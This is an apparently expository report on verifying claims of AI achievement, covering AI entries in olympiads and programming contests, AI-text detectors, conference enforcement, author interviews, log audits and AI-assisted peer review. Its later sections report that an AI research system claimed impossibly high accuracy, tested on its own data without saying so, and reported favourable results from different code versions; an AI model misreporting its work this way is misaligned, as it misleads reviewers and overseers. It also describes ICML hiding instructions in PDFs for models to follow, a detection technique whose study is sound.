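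The 2025 world final took place in Baku on September 4, with 139 teams and 12 problems. According to CPHOF (2025), a site that records contest results, St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems and the University of Tokyo came second with 10. OpenAI's system solved all 12. In OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, it got 11 right on the first attempt and the hardest on the ninth. It combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, which chose the answers to submit. None of the models had special training for the contest, and they could run their code but had no internet access.

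Google's system solved ten problems, as Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. Its total time of 677 minutes would have put it second, ahead of Tokyo's 1,116. No student team solved one of the ten, Problem C, which was about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution, tested it in a terminal and built on one another's attempts.

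TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (2025) reports that the organisers used the same problems, tests, memory limits and hardware for the AI entries. This made the marking fair, but the working conditions differed because a team's three students share one keyboard, while any number of AI agents can type at once. As at the Olympiad, the organisers confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not validate the systems that produced them.

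| Result | Time | Computing power | Parallel attempts | Human help | Official entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, IMO 2024: 28 of 42 | Two to three days | No figure | No figure | Experts translated the problems | No; outside experts marked it |
| Google, IMO 2025: 35 of 42 | 4.5 hours a day | No figure | Yes, number not given | Hints and sample solutions in advance | Not a contestant; IMO coordinators marked it |
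| OpenAI, IMO 2025: 35 of 42 | 4.5 hours a day | No figure | No figure | None reported | No; OpenAI's own panel marked it |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, IMO 2026: 42 of 42 | Set limit, length not given | No figure | No figure | None, says Xiaohongshu | Not contestants; IMO organisers marked them, says Xiaohongshu |
| OpenAI, ICPC 2025: 12 of 12 | 5 hours | No figure | Several models; nine submissions on one problem | None reported | Yes, in a separate AI track |
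| Google, ICPC 2025: 10 of 12 | 5 hours, starting ten minutes late | No figure | Several agents, number not given | None reported | Yes, in a separate AI track |

Without figures for computing power, nobody outside the companies can work out how much it cost to solve a problem. The ICPC record gives more information about repeated attempts, because every submission goes to the official judge. At the Olympiad, a system can discard many bad proofs before submitting one for marking.

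Other contests are now setting rules for AI entrants. In February 2026 the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics planned to discuss an AI competition "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025" (IOI, *IC 2026 Feb Minutes*, 2026). The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, opened a separate track for AI models in 2026. Its rules rank open and proprietary models together and let companies compete remotely (IOAI, 2026). Each model beyond a free allowance costs €25,000, which should discourage companies from entering many versions and advertising only the best. Companies may also nominate a member of the track's jury, subject to approval. That looks like a conflict of interest, though national team leaders also sit on the jury of the mathematical Olympiad.

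### Prizes judged by taste

Two art juries can reasonably choose different winners, because there is no correct answer to check their choices against. In 2022 Jason Allen won a prize for emerging digital artists at the Colorado State Fair with an image he had made using Midjourney, an AI image generator. He had named Midjourney on the entry, but the judges said afterwards that they had not known it was an AI program, and that they would have given him the prize even if they had known.

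The following year the German photographer Boris Eldagsen won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards with *The Electrician*, an AI-generated image in the style of an old portrait of two women. He refused the prize, saying he had entered to find out whether competitions were ready for AI images. The organisers said he had told them about AI's role before they announced the result, though he had not disclosed it when he entered.

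These wins show that a person working with an image generator could make a picture that a jury preferred to the other entries. They are weak evidence of what the generator can do alone. Allen reported using at least 624 prompts and then edited the image, so much of what the judges liked may have come from his choosing among hundreds of candidates. What a win shows also depends on the strength of the other entries, and a state-fair category and an international award attract very different competitors.

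Neither win shows whether judges can reliably tell AI images from photographs. A 2024 case suggests that they struggle to recognise both. Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of another photography competition, where it won a jury award and the public vote before the organisers disqualified it. A milestone for AI art therefore needs the same blinding as one for AI-written papers, and it should specify who chooses the image.

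### Online contests

Contests that people enter from home have had to deal with contestants secretly using AI. Codeforces, a large competitive programming site, restricted AI use in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, a model much better at such problems than its predecessors. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem or for minor help with typing code, but not to solve it. The rule is hard to enforce because software can catch contestants who copy from one another by comparing their programs, but a model can write a different program for each person.

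Advent of Code, a popular set of programming puzzles released each December, had asked people not to use AI to get onto its global leaderboard. In 2024, some entrants still posted times too short for a person to have read the puzzle. The contest's creator, Eric Wastl, removed the leaderboard in 2025, citing the stress it caused and behaviour outside the spirit of the contest. He did not name AI as a reason, so it was at most one of several causes.

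Hacking contests differ from other competitions because they usually allow any tool. In the common "capture the flag" format, players break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden strings of text. In 2025 the research group Palisade ran AI tracks at two such contests. The best AI teams finished in the top 5 per cent of about 400 teams at one and the top 10 per cent of about 8,000 at the other. Human teams can use the same models, so a high place now reflects the team's skill, its choice of model and how much it spends on running that model.

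Entrants who secretly use AI spoil the human comparison that makes contests useful. Suppose a model beats 95 per cent of unaided players, and 100 of the 1,000 entrants secretly use that model. It beats 855 of the 900 unaided players and ties with the other 100, so it ranks above only 85.5 per cent of the field, even though it is no worse than before. As with licensing exams, a forecaster should take the human scores from a supervised event, or from a year before such models existed.

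Finals held in one room still provide a sound comparison. In July 2025 AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invited leading programmers to Tokyo for a ten-hour final on an optimisation problem, in which entrants look for the best solution they can find because nobody knows the perfect one. OpenAI openly entered a system, which came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. The task was closer to research than an Olympiad problem is, because it was longer and had no answer key, but the organisers still chose the problem and how to score it.

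## Finding out what the AI itself did

When a competition final is held in one room, the organisers can watch who does the work. An editor or forecaster usually sees only the result and may be misled about who produced it. A developer may credit an AI system with work that people did, which makes AI look more capable than it is. An author may submit an AI's work as their own, and then an institution accepts AI work without anybody counting it.

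Software that detects AI-written text can help expose hidden AI use, but it does little to reveal hidden human work. Text looks machine-made even if people did the research and a model only wrote it up, so checking for human help requires records of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, lists hidden human labour among the things that evaluations rarely measure.

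### Whether readers can tell

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, created 33 fake students at the University of Reading and entered them for online psychology exams taken at home. GPT-4 wrote all 63 submissions, and nobody edited its prose. Markers who did not know about the experiment failed to detect 94 per cent of them. On average, the AI submissions scored half a grade boundary higher than the real students' answers. Like these markers, most referees have no special reason to suspect any particular submission.

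Readers who know that some texts come from AI can still be bad at identifying which ones. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, gave eight urologists 60 abstracts: 15 from published studies, and 45 that three current models had written about the same studies. The urologists' confidence had no relation to their accuracy, and they agreed with one another no more than by chance. Earlier results vary. Hack and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which reviewers identified 68 per cent of ChatGPT's abstracts, and a 2024 essay contest in which reviewers for the journal *Stroke* were right exactly half the time. The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) reports that teachers of English as a second language recognised AI essays with 61 per cent accuracy, and 67 per cent after a little practice.

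Regular use of the models seems to help much more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to distinguish newspaper and magazine articles from ones that a model had written under the same headlines. Five of them often wrote with AI, and four rarely or never did.

| Readers | AI writer | AI texts recognised | Human texts wrongly called AI |
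|---|---|---|---|
| Four occasional users or non-users, 2025 | GPT-4o | 57% | 52% |
| Five frequent users, 2025 | GPT-4o | 93% | 3% |
| Eight urologists, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 38% |
| Eight urologists, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 38% |
| Eight urologists, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 38% |

The two columns on the right are informative only when compared. A urologist's verdict of "AI" was about as likely for a human abstract as for one by Claude, so it gave almost no information about who wrote the abstract. The same verdict from a frequent user was about 28 times as likely for an AI article as for a human one.

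Across all 300 articles, which also included work by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro, a majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong only once. But one of them, who had recognised 87 per cent of GPT-4o's articles, recognised only 17 per cent of o1-pro's, and none once the model was told to sound human. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. Skill at spotting one model's writing may therefore not carry over to the next, and neither study tested frequent users against the models of 2026. The articles were also short and needed no specialist knowledge. A journal that wants human judgement on this question should ask several people who use the models every day, rather than expect its ordinary referees to notice.

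### How a detector works

An AI-text detector uses statistical patterns in a passage to estimate whether a language model wrote it. Detectors vary widely in accuracy. OpenAI withdrew its own, which recognised only 26 per cent of AI text. In the tests by Russell and colleagues, the commercial detector Pangram did almost as well as the five frequent users together. Of the articles o1-pro wrote with instructions to sound human, Pangram recognised 90 per cent, its rival GPTZero 47 per cent and the open-source tool Binoculars 7 per cent.

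Pangram divides a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each one contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. The document's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram flags. A score of 100 per cent means that Pangram flagged every window, which can happen even if people wrote some of the sentences in each.

A long window gives the software more evidence, but one flag then covers several paragraphs, some of which a person may have written. With a short window, the software locates the AI text more precisely but misses more of it.

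### The NeurIPS position papers

NeurIPS required position papers to be substantially human-written. Authors could use AI in their research, but in the paper itself only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and they had to state how they had used it. The chairs ran the submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and 273 of 969 papers (28.2 per cent) scored 100 per cent.

The chairs thought this suspiciously high, so they checked the software for faults by running it on 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so any flag would be an error. None reached 50 per cent. Of 204 FAccT papers from 2025, 1 per cent reached 50 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent of the NeurIPS position papers of 2026. The share of NeurIPS position papers scoring 90 per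 cent or more also rose, from 11.9 per cent in 2025 to 42.7 per cent in 2026.

Next they tried smaller windows, and tested each size on ten position papers that they had ChatGPT write.

| Window | Ten ChatGPT papers: average score | Ten ChatGPT papers: scoring 90% or more | 2026 submissions: scoring 90% or more | 2026 submissions: scoring 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 | 42.7% | 28.2% |
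| About 100 words | 91% | 7 | 12.7% | 2.2% |
| About 50 words | 62% | 0 | Not reported | Not reported |

The share of papers with a perfect score fell from more than a quarter to about one in fifty, although the papers were the same. The headline figure of 28.2 per cent therefore depends as much on a software setting as on what the authors did. The chairs chose the 100-word windows, accepting that they would miss more AI text in exchange for firmer claims about the text they detected.

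They also took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 work on each passage in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged the passages that the model had written or substantially rewritten, but none that it had only proofread or lightly edited. When the model completed a passage that a person had begun, Pangram never flagged it if the model had written 20 per cent or less.

#### The decisions

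The chairs rejected 178 submissions, 18.4 per cent of the total, without review and normally without appeal:

- 77 scored at least 90 per cent.
- 79 scored at least 80 per cent and had something else against them. Either an author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them above this threshold, or an author had another submission that the chairs were rejecting.
- 22 scored at least 50 per cent although their authors had declared that they used no AI, or had declared nothing.

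Another 123 papers scored between 80 and 90 per cent and had no other evidence against them. Their authors had until June 15 to prove that they had followed the rules. They needed an online copy with its version history, and had to mark the last draft before AI edited the text, the draft just after the AI's largest edits, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result.

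#### Objections

The calibration samples were small. By the method used earlier for Utah's prescription renewals, no errors in 159 papers is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.9 per cent, or 18 of the 969 submissions. The true rate was probably lower for most of the papers that the chairs acted on, because these had scored at least 80 per cent and no 2022 paper had reached 50 per cent. This doesn't apply to the 22 papers for which 50 per cent was enough. The 2022 papers also aren't evidence of how the software treats an author in 2026 who legitimately had a model polish every paragraph. The chairs had only ten passages for checking that, and no errors in ten is compatible with a rate as high as 26 per cent.

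Translation is a harder case. The chairs classed it as "borderline permissible", since an author may write a whole paper in Korean and have a model put it into English. The model would then have written all of the English, though the ideas were the author's. Scarfe and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers.

Under the rule about solo papers, two papers could both score 85 per cent and only one be open to appeal, because of what else the other's author had submitted. The chairs reasoned, plausibly, that somebody who writes several papers alone in one season is more likely to have had help from AI, but that is evidence about the author's habits, not about the paper.

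The chairs put the burden of proof on authors, arguing that reviewers should not have to spend time checking text that its authors may not have checked. That is reasonable as a policy for the future, when the chairs expect records of how a text was written to be normal, but it was harsh on anyone who had written honestly in a program that keeps no history.

None of this shows who came up with the ideas in the rejected papers, which is what a forecaster would want to know. The rejections don't show that the papers were bad either, because no reviewer had read them.

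### From an error rate to wrongly accused authors

NeurIPS cites audits that found Pangram's false-positive rate to be below 0.1 per cent. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions in 2026, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). If people had written all of them, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would wrongly flag about 20.

Now suppose that AI wrote 5 per cent of the papers and that the detector catches 90 per cent of those. It correctly flags 879 papers. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 18,549, which is 19. About 2 per cent of its flags are therefore wrong. In general, if $s$ is the share of AI-written papers, $c$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

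$$\frac{(1-s)f}{(1-s)f+sc}$$

| False-positive rate | Human-written papers flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 2% |
| 1% | 185 | 17% |
| 2% | 371 | 30% |

The last row is plausible. Pangram wrongly flagged 3 of the 150 human-written articles (2 per cent) in tests by Russell and colleagues. Those tests used an older version on short news articles, so they don't refute the audits, but an error rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another.

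Conferences can reduce the danger by requiring many flags per paper. A nine-page paper has about 20 windows of the default size. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, about 2 per cent of human-written papers would have at least one flagged window, but almost none would have 80 per cent of their windows flagged. The windows are not independent, however, because a person whose style resembles a model's writes that way throughout the paper.

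ICLR reduced the harm from the software's errors in another way. For its 2026 conference it used detectors only to choose papers for a closer look, and acted only if an area chair or senior area chair then found concrete evidence such as a false claim or an invented reference. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, area chairs would spend some time reading 185 wrongly flagged papers, whose authors would probably never find out. The method works only against careless users, because a well-checked AI paper contains no such evidence.

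### Invented references and the IEEE Access test

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. Such a reference is better evidence of AI use than a detector's score, because anyone can check whether the paper exists. It shows that nobody checked the bibliography, but a person may still have done the research and asked a model only to tidy the citations.

*AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports a Columbia University study of PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from about 4 in 10,000 in 2023 to about 57 in 10,000 by early 2026. These papers had been through journals' checks. A fourteenfold rise is hard to explain without language models, but the figure captures only careless use, so it doesn't measure how many authors used them.

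Penalties for unchecked AI output have become severe. ICLR rejects papers with invented references, which it treats as a breach of its code of ethics. In May 2026 arXiv, the site where many researchers post papers before review, announced a one-year ban for every author on a submission that contains clear proof that nobody checked a model's output. After the ban, arXiv will host their papers only if a journal or conference has already accepted them.

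*記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes how Benjamin Skuse, a journalist at *IEEE Spectrum*, made two optics manuscripts with AI and gave them to *IEEE Access*, a large engineering journal that had agreed to the test. The journal's pre-check found problems with citations.

Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to write a manuscript about research that nobody had done. One screening tool found 12 invented references, and another could not verify 24. A specialist in the field thought the manuscript looked professional but doubted some of its physics.

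The second manuscript came from the research system FARS, which ran real computations. It had no invented references. The screening tools did not flag its graphs, but Jenny Mahoney, the journal's executive editor, noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in them. She said the journal would have rejected the paper for relying so heavily on work that had not been peer-reviewed. Neither manuscript reached a referee.

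Mahoney knew that both manuscripts came from AI and was looking for faults, so an editor with hundreds of ordinary submissions might have missed the labels. Two manuscripts are also too few to give a detection rate. Still, comparing them shows a limit of checking references, which caught a fabricated study but didn't help with a system that cites real papers, as several 2026 research systems now reliably do.

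#### What authors declare

FARS had included a sentence in the second manuscript saying that an automated research system had produced it. Skuse deleted the sentence and put his own name on the paper. Nothing stops a real author from doing the same, and an author who wants to be published has good reason to, because an honest declaration can bring extra scrutiny or, at a venue like the position-paper track, rejection.

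Pangram flagged at least half the text of each of the 22 NeurIPS papers in the last group above, and none of their authors had disclosed using AI. There were probably more such papers among those that the chairs rejected on their scores alone. A count of papers whose authors disclose AI use is therefore a minimum, and a rise in that count may reflect new rules or changing norms as much as more use. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) point out in *greCAPTCHA* that a signed declaration records that an author accepts responsibility for a paper, but not whether the author understands it well enough to take that responsibility.

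### Questioning the authors

机器之心 recounts an experiment that Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and an editor-in-chief of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), ran in August 2026. Over two weeks, he picked ten submissions that he would otherwise have rejected without review and invited their authors to talk about them. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one did not turn up to the call.

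For the remaining seven papers, Shah spoke to the authors. He first asked simple questions about what problem the paper addressed, what a symbol meant and where the text supported a claim in the abstract, then harder ones about the methods.

- One author answered everything.
- Three could explain the general idea but struggled with the technical details.
- Three could not answer the simple questions. Each had submitted the paper as its only author.

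For two papers, authors who had failed the simple questions later emailed written answers, which Pangram scored as 100 per cent AI. Shah rejected all ten papers. The one author who had answered everything had made a serious error in a main claim, but was the only one Shah invited to resubmit.

These papers were already heading for rejection, so the three-in-seven figure can't be generalized to all TMLR authors. The interviews also took Shah 20 to 25 hours, and no journal could do this for every submission. But unlike a detector or a reference check, an interview can reveal that someone did not do the research, because they cannot say what the paper is about. This holds whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

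greCAPTCHA, which Shah developed with Payan and colleagues, is an attempt to automate the interview. Authors upload a paper and state what they contributed, and a language model writes questions for them to answer under supervision. The team tested 31 researchers, each on one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper, with eight questions and 15 minutes for each. The scores separated the two kinds of paper with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper would beat a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90 per cent of the time.

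The format of the questions mattered a great deal. According to 机器之心, the multiple-choice questions barely distinguished authors from strangers (0.595, where 0.5 is chance) because the answers were in the text, and the figure rose to 0.934 without those questions. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own paper.

Even at its best setting, the test misjudged about one case in five, far too many to justify automatic rejection. Some participants were asked about a co-author's part of the work, and one participant's answer about something he had designed himself conflicted with the marking scheme. A dishonest author could also study for weeks, longer than the participants had. Payan and colleagues would consider that a partial success, since the author would at least have learned what the paper claims.

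Even a good interview can't confirm that an AI did the research alone, because the developer's staff will have read the paper and can discuss it fluently whether they guided every step or none.

### Reading the working files

To check whether an AI system worked autonomously, or whether its work was sound, someone has to read its files. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo et al., 2025) shows how much a finished paper can hide. Luo and colleagues gave two research systems, one of them the AI Scientist-v2, an invented task of classifying strings of coloured shapes, and secretly corrupted some of the labels. With 20 per cent of the test labels wrong, an honest method could score only about 80 per cent accuracy, but two of the AI Scientist-v2's ten runs under that condition reported 100 per cent.

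The system had not cheated by looking at the answers, but in several runs it had tested its method on part of the data or on data it had made up. The paper sometimes did not mention this, in which case a referee would see only an excellent result.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the files help an auditor. They collected 200 projects for each of four flaws: choosing an easy benchmark, letting test data leak into training, reporting a misleading measure, and trying many methods but reporting only the one with the best test result. Half of each set had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The auditor was a language model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

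| What the auditor read | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| The paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

A later version of the study, which Liu and colleagues cite, raises the last column to 53.7 and 81.5 per cent. These are the shares of all projects, flawed and sound, that the auditor judged correctly, so 53.7 per cent is not the share of flaws it found. With only the paper, the auditor did barely better than chance.

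In the first version, the auditor, given only the paper, was 1.06 times as likely to flag a flawed project as a sound one. With the files, the ratio was 2.6. A flag was then useful evidence but well short of proof, since the auditor still flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. A newer model or a patient expert would probably do better. The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, which may make them easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

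An auditor sometimes has to run the code as well as read the files. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents a competing research system, reran the final programs behind 12 papers by the AI Scientist-v2 and got the reported score for only five. In four of the seven failures, the model that wrote the paper had received results from every stage of the project and reported a more favourable one from a different version of the code. One paper's score was 56 per cent too high. The competing system's own papers passed all 12 checks. Its makers had an interest in that comparison, but their explanation of the errors is specific enough for others to confirm.

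### What a claimant should supply

The milestone proposed earlier relies on three arbiters who read the system's complete logs. They would need these records, whether the claim concerns a paper, a patent or a proof:

| Record | What it lets the arbiters check |
|---|---|
| Every message from people to the system, with its date | Whether anyone suggested a question, a method or a correction |
| The system's prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and intermediate results | Where the main idea came from, and whether the system followed its own plan |
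| All ideas, runs and drafts, including the abandoned ones, with a note of who abandoned them | How often the system succeeds, and how much people's choices helped |
| Code and data, with the run behind each reported number | Whether the results are real |
| The document's version history and all replies to referees or examiners | What people wrote or changed |
| The hours people worked, and on what | Labour that left no trace in the system's own logs |
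| Every submission, with the reviews and decisions | How many attempts came before the success |

Most of this is easy to keep. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) notes that current systems may already log their prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, intermediate outputs and execution traces. People's choices are easier to lose. For example, when Lu and colleagues filtered the AI Scientist's outputs by hand, a log of the system's actions would not have shown their reasons. A developer who wants credit for autonomy should record such decisions as they happen.

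Claimants can also edit their logs. Luo and colleagues did this for honest reasons when they planted data leaks in existing projects and altered the logs to match. To guard against later edits, a developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the files at the time of submission. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the files, and any change to them would produce a different hash. A matching hash proves that the records have not changed since submission, but they could have been false from the start. If the system runs on another company's model, that company's record of the requests provides an independent check. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own models, so their claims lack this check.

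The arbiters can avoid much of the problem by running the system themselves, on computers they control and on a subject they choose that day. Ten new papers would cost around $11,000 at FARS's cost per paper. If those papers are about as good as the accepted one, gaps in the original logs matter much less. If they are much worse, the arbiters should ask the developer what people contributed the first time.

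## Checking how far AI has changed the reviewing

Complete records can show who did the research behind a paper, but its acceptance counts as an expert judgement only if experts reviewed it. Some reviewers now have a language model write their reviews. When they do, acceptance partly reflects how one model rates another's work, and the error rates from the 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS experiments may no longer apply.

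### How many reviews AI writes

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can run detection software on all of them. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Pangram's software had classed 15,899 of the reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated.

In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and ran it on samples from later years. It classed almost none of the ICLR reviews from 2022 and 2023 as AI-generated, 7 per cent of those from 2024 and 20 per cent of those from 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, the figures were 2 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025. The near-zero figures for 2022 and 2023 suggest that the detector rarely mistakes a human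 review for an AI one. However, the AI reviews in its training data all came from a single model, so it may miss reviews written by other models.

Many more reviews contain some AI text. At the journal *Organization Science*, nearly 40 per cent do, according to Scalene, a newsletter on peer review, and the fastest-growing group is reviews in which AI produced 30 to 70 per cent of the text. A person may still have made the judgement in those reviews, so fully AI-generated reviews matter more to a forecaster.

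ICLR 2026 papers had about four reviews each. If the fully AI-generated ones had fallen on papers at random, the share of papers with at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.21)^4\approx 0.61$$

About 20 per cent of papers would have had two or more AI-written reviews, and 3 per cent would have had three or four. So panels would often have had one AI-written review, but rarely a majority of them.

### ICML's rules and penalties

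ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025 and replaced the ban with two policies in 2026. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use a model at any stage. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29 per cent of main-track papers. The organisers assigned each reviewer one policy, and nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the conservative one.

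To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each PDF that a person would not see but a model would usually follow. The instruction was to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 795 reviews by 506 reviewers contained the phrases, although all 506 had agreed to use no AI. After checking every case by hand, the organisers deleted the reviews. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because the author who had to review in return for submitting had broken the rule.

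The organisers estimated the chance of any false accusation at about 1 in 10,000. But the check mainly caught careless reviewers, who gave a model the whole PDF and pasted in its answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds two broader measures.

| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
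| Reviewers who admitted a use of AI that their policy barred | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed | 48% | 63% |

The second row comes from an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses. Volunteers may be more honest than other reviewers, and the organisers left out anyone they had already caught. In the third row, people may have written some of the flagged reviews and used a model to polish them. The true rate of rule-breaking under the conservative policy is uncertain, but it was clearly far above 1.5 per cent.

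The organisers also ran an experiment. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved a random tenth (1,686 papers) to the conservative one. Of those papers, 27.0 per cent were accepted, against 26.5 per cent of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale. The largest difference was in the length of the reviews, which were about 7 per cent longer under the permissive policy.

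This is reassuring about limited AI help, but reviewers in both groups used AI, so the experiment compares lower AI use with higher AI use. Pangram found AI text in about 41 per cent of the reviews of the moved papers and 63 per cent of the others, a gap of 22 points. If each such review had scored its paper a quarter of a point higher than a human-written one, the two averages would have differed by about $0.25\times0.22=0.055$, roughly the largest difference consistent with the data. The effect per review is therefore probably smaller than a quarter of a point. The experiment shows much less about reviews that a model writes from start to finish, because a policy change mostly affects reviewers who follow policies.

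### Whether AI reviewers favour AI papers

A more specific worry is that models prefer text like their own, in which case AI-written papers would have an advantage with AI-assisted reviewers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for this in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They counted a text as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a model had produced more than 15 per cent of it. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, the average ratings were:

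| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to papers written with and without AI assistance, but the increase was much larger for AI-assisted papers. This looks like favouritism, and the extra 0.38 points remained after Sharma and colleagues allowed for differences between research areas.

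Paper quality turned out to be the explanation. AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, with human reviewers rating them about a point lower. When Sharma and colleagues compared papers of similar quality, they found that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, with no sign of special treatment for AI text.

This is only partly good news for a forecaster, because leniency towards weak papers raises the false-acceptance rate, and a poor AI system produces weak papers. Suppose AI-assisted reviewing raised that rate from 17 to 25 per cent (an invented figure) and left the false-rejection rate at 52 per cent. The likelihood ratio for one pass would fall from 2.8 to 1.9, and a 20 per cent prior would rise to 32 per cent instead of 41.

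Sharma and colleagues also had models write complete reviews on their own. The models' ratings were so similar that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who used a model as an aid were much less lenient than the models alone, so their own judgement still mattered. However, given the same reviewer scores, area chairs' AI-assisted summaries were more likely than human-written ones to recommend acceptance, while fully AI-generated summaries were harsher.

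These results are observational, and the papers are mostly human work with some AI text. Only about 3 per cent of papers in the latest ICLR data exceeded the 15 per cent threshold. Papers from autonomous research systems could fare differently because they have different weaknesses.

### Why studies of AI reviews disagree

Two studies from October 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that a model's reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they tried. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and found the models harsh, inconsistent and prone to missing errors.

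Both results can be right, because the studies tested different parts of a reviewer's job. King and Worthington measured how useful the comments looked to a reader. Hamroun measured whether the models caught errors and whether their verdicts agreed with a journal's decision.

#### Helpful comments

King and Worthington took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. In a survey, 88 per cent of the authors who replied rated their review as high or very high quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each paper twice, once with the same guidelines as the human experts and once with tailored instructions and web search.

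A model from another company, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared the AI and human reviews of each paper. It ranked each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times. The AI review won in 87 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the aspect, according to the chart on King and Worthington's web page. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources.

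An AI judge may prefer AI reviews just for their prose style. To check, the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the model's style, and the judge still preferred the AI reviews. It also preferred them when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length, according to Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. Length was worth checking because area chairs at ICML gave longer reviews higher marks. The most convincing evidence comes from three former journal editors, who preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews, though those judgements covered only ten randomly chosen pairs.

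King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after authors followed the advice. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers are also not supposed to dwell on whether a paper meets a particular journal's standard, so the study does not estimate how often AI reviewers would accept the wrong papers. Turner, who has argued for using AI as a quality check in peer review, accepts that AI can do the part of reviewing that helps authors but thinks an accountable editor should still decide what to publish.

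Earlier comparisons of AI and human reviews of real journal manuscripts had mixed results. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) mentions one covering 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher on five of seven criteria.

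*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system assessed each paper in stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before revising it. It cost less than $1 per paper and was designed not to give scores or recommendations.

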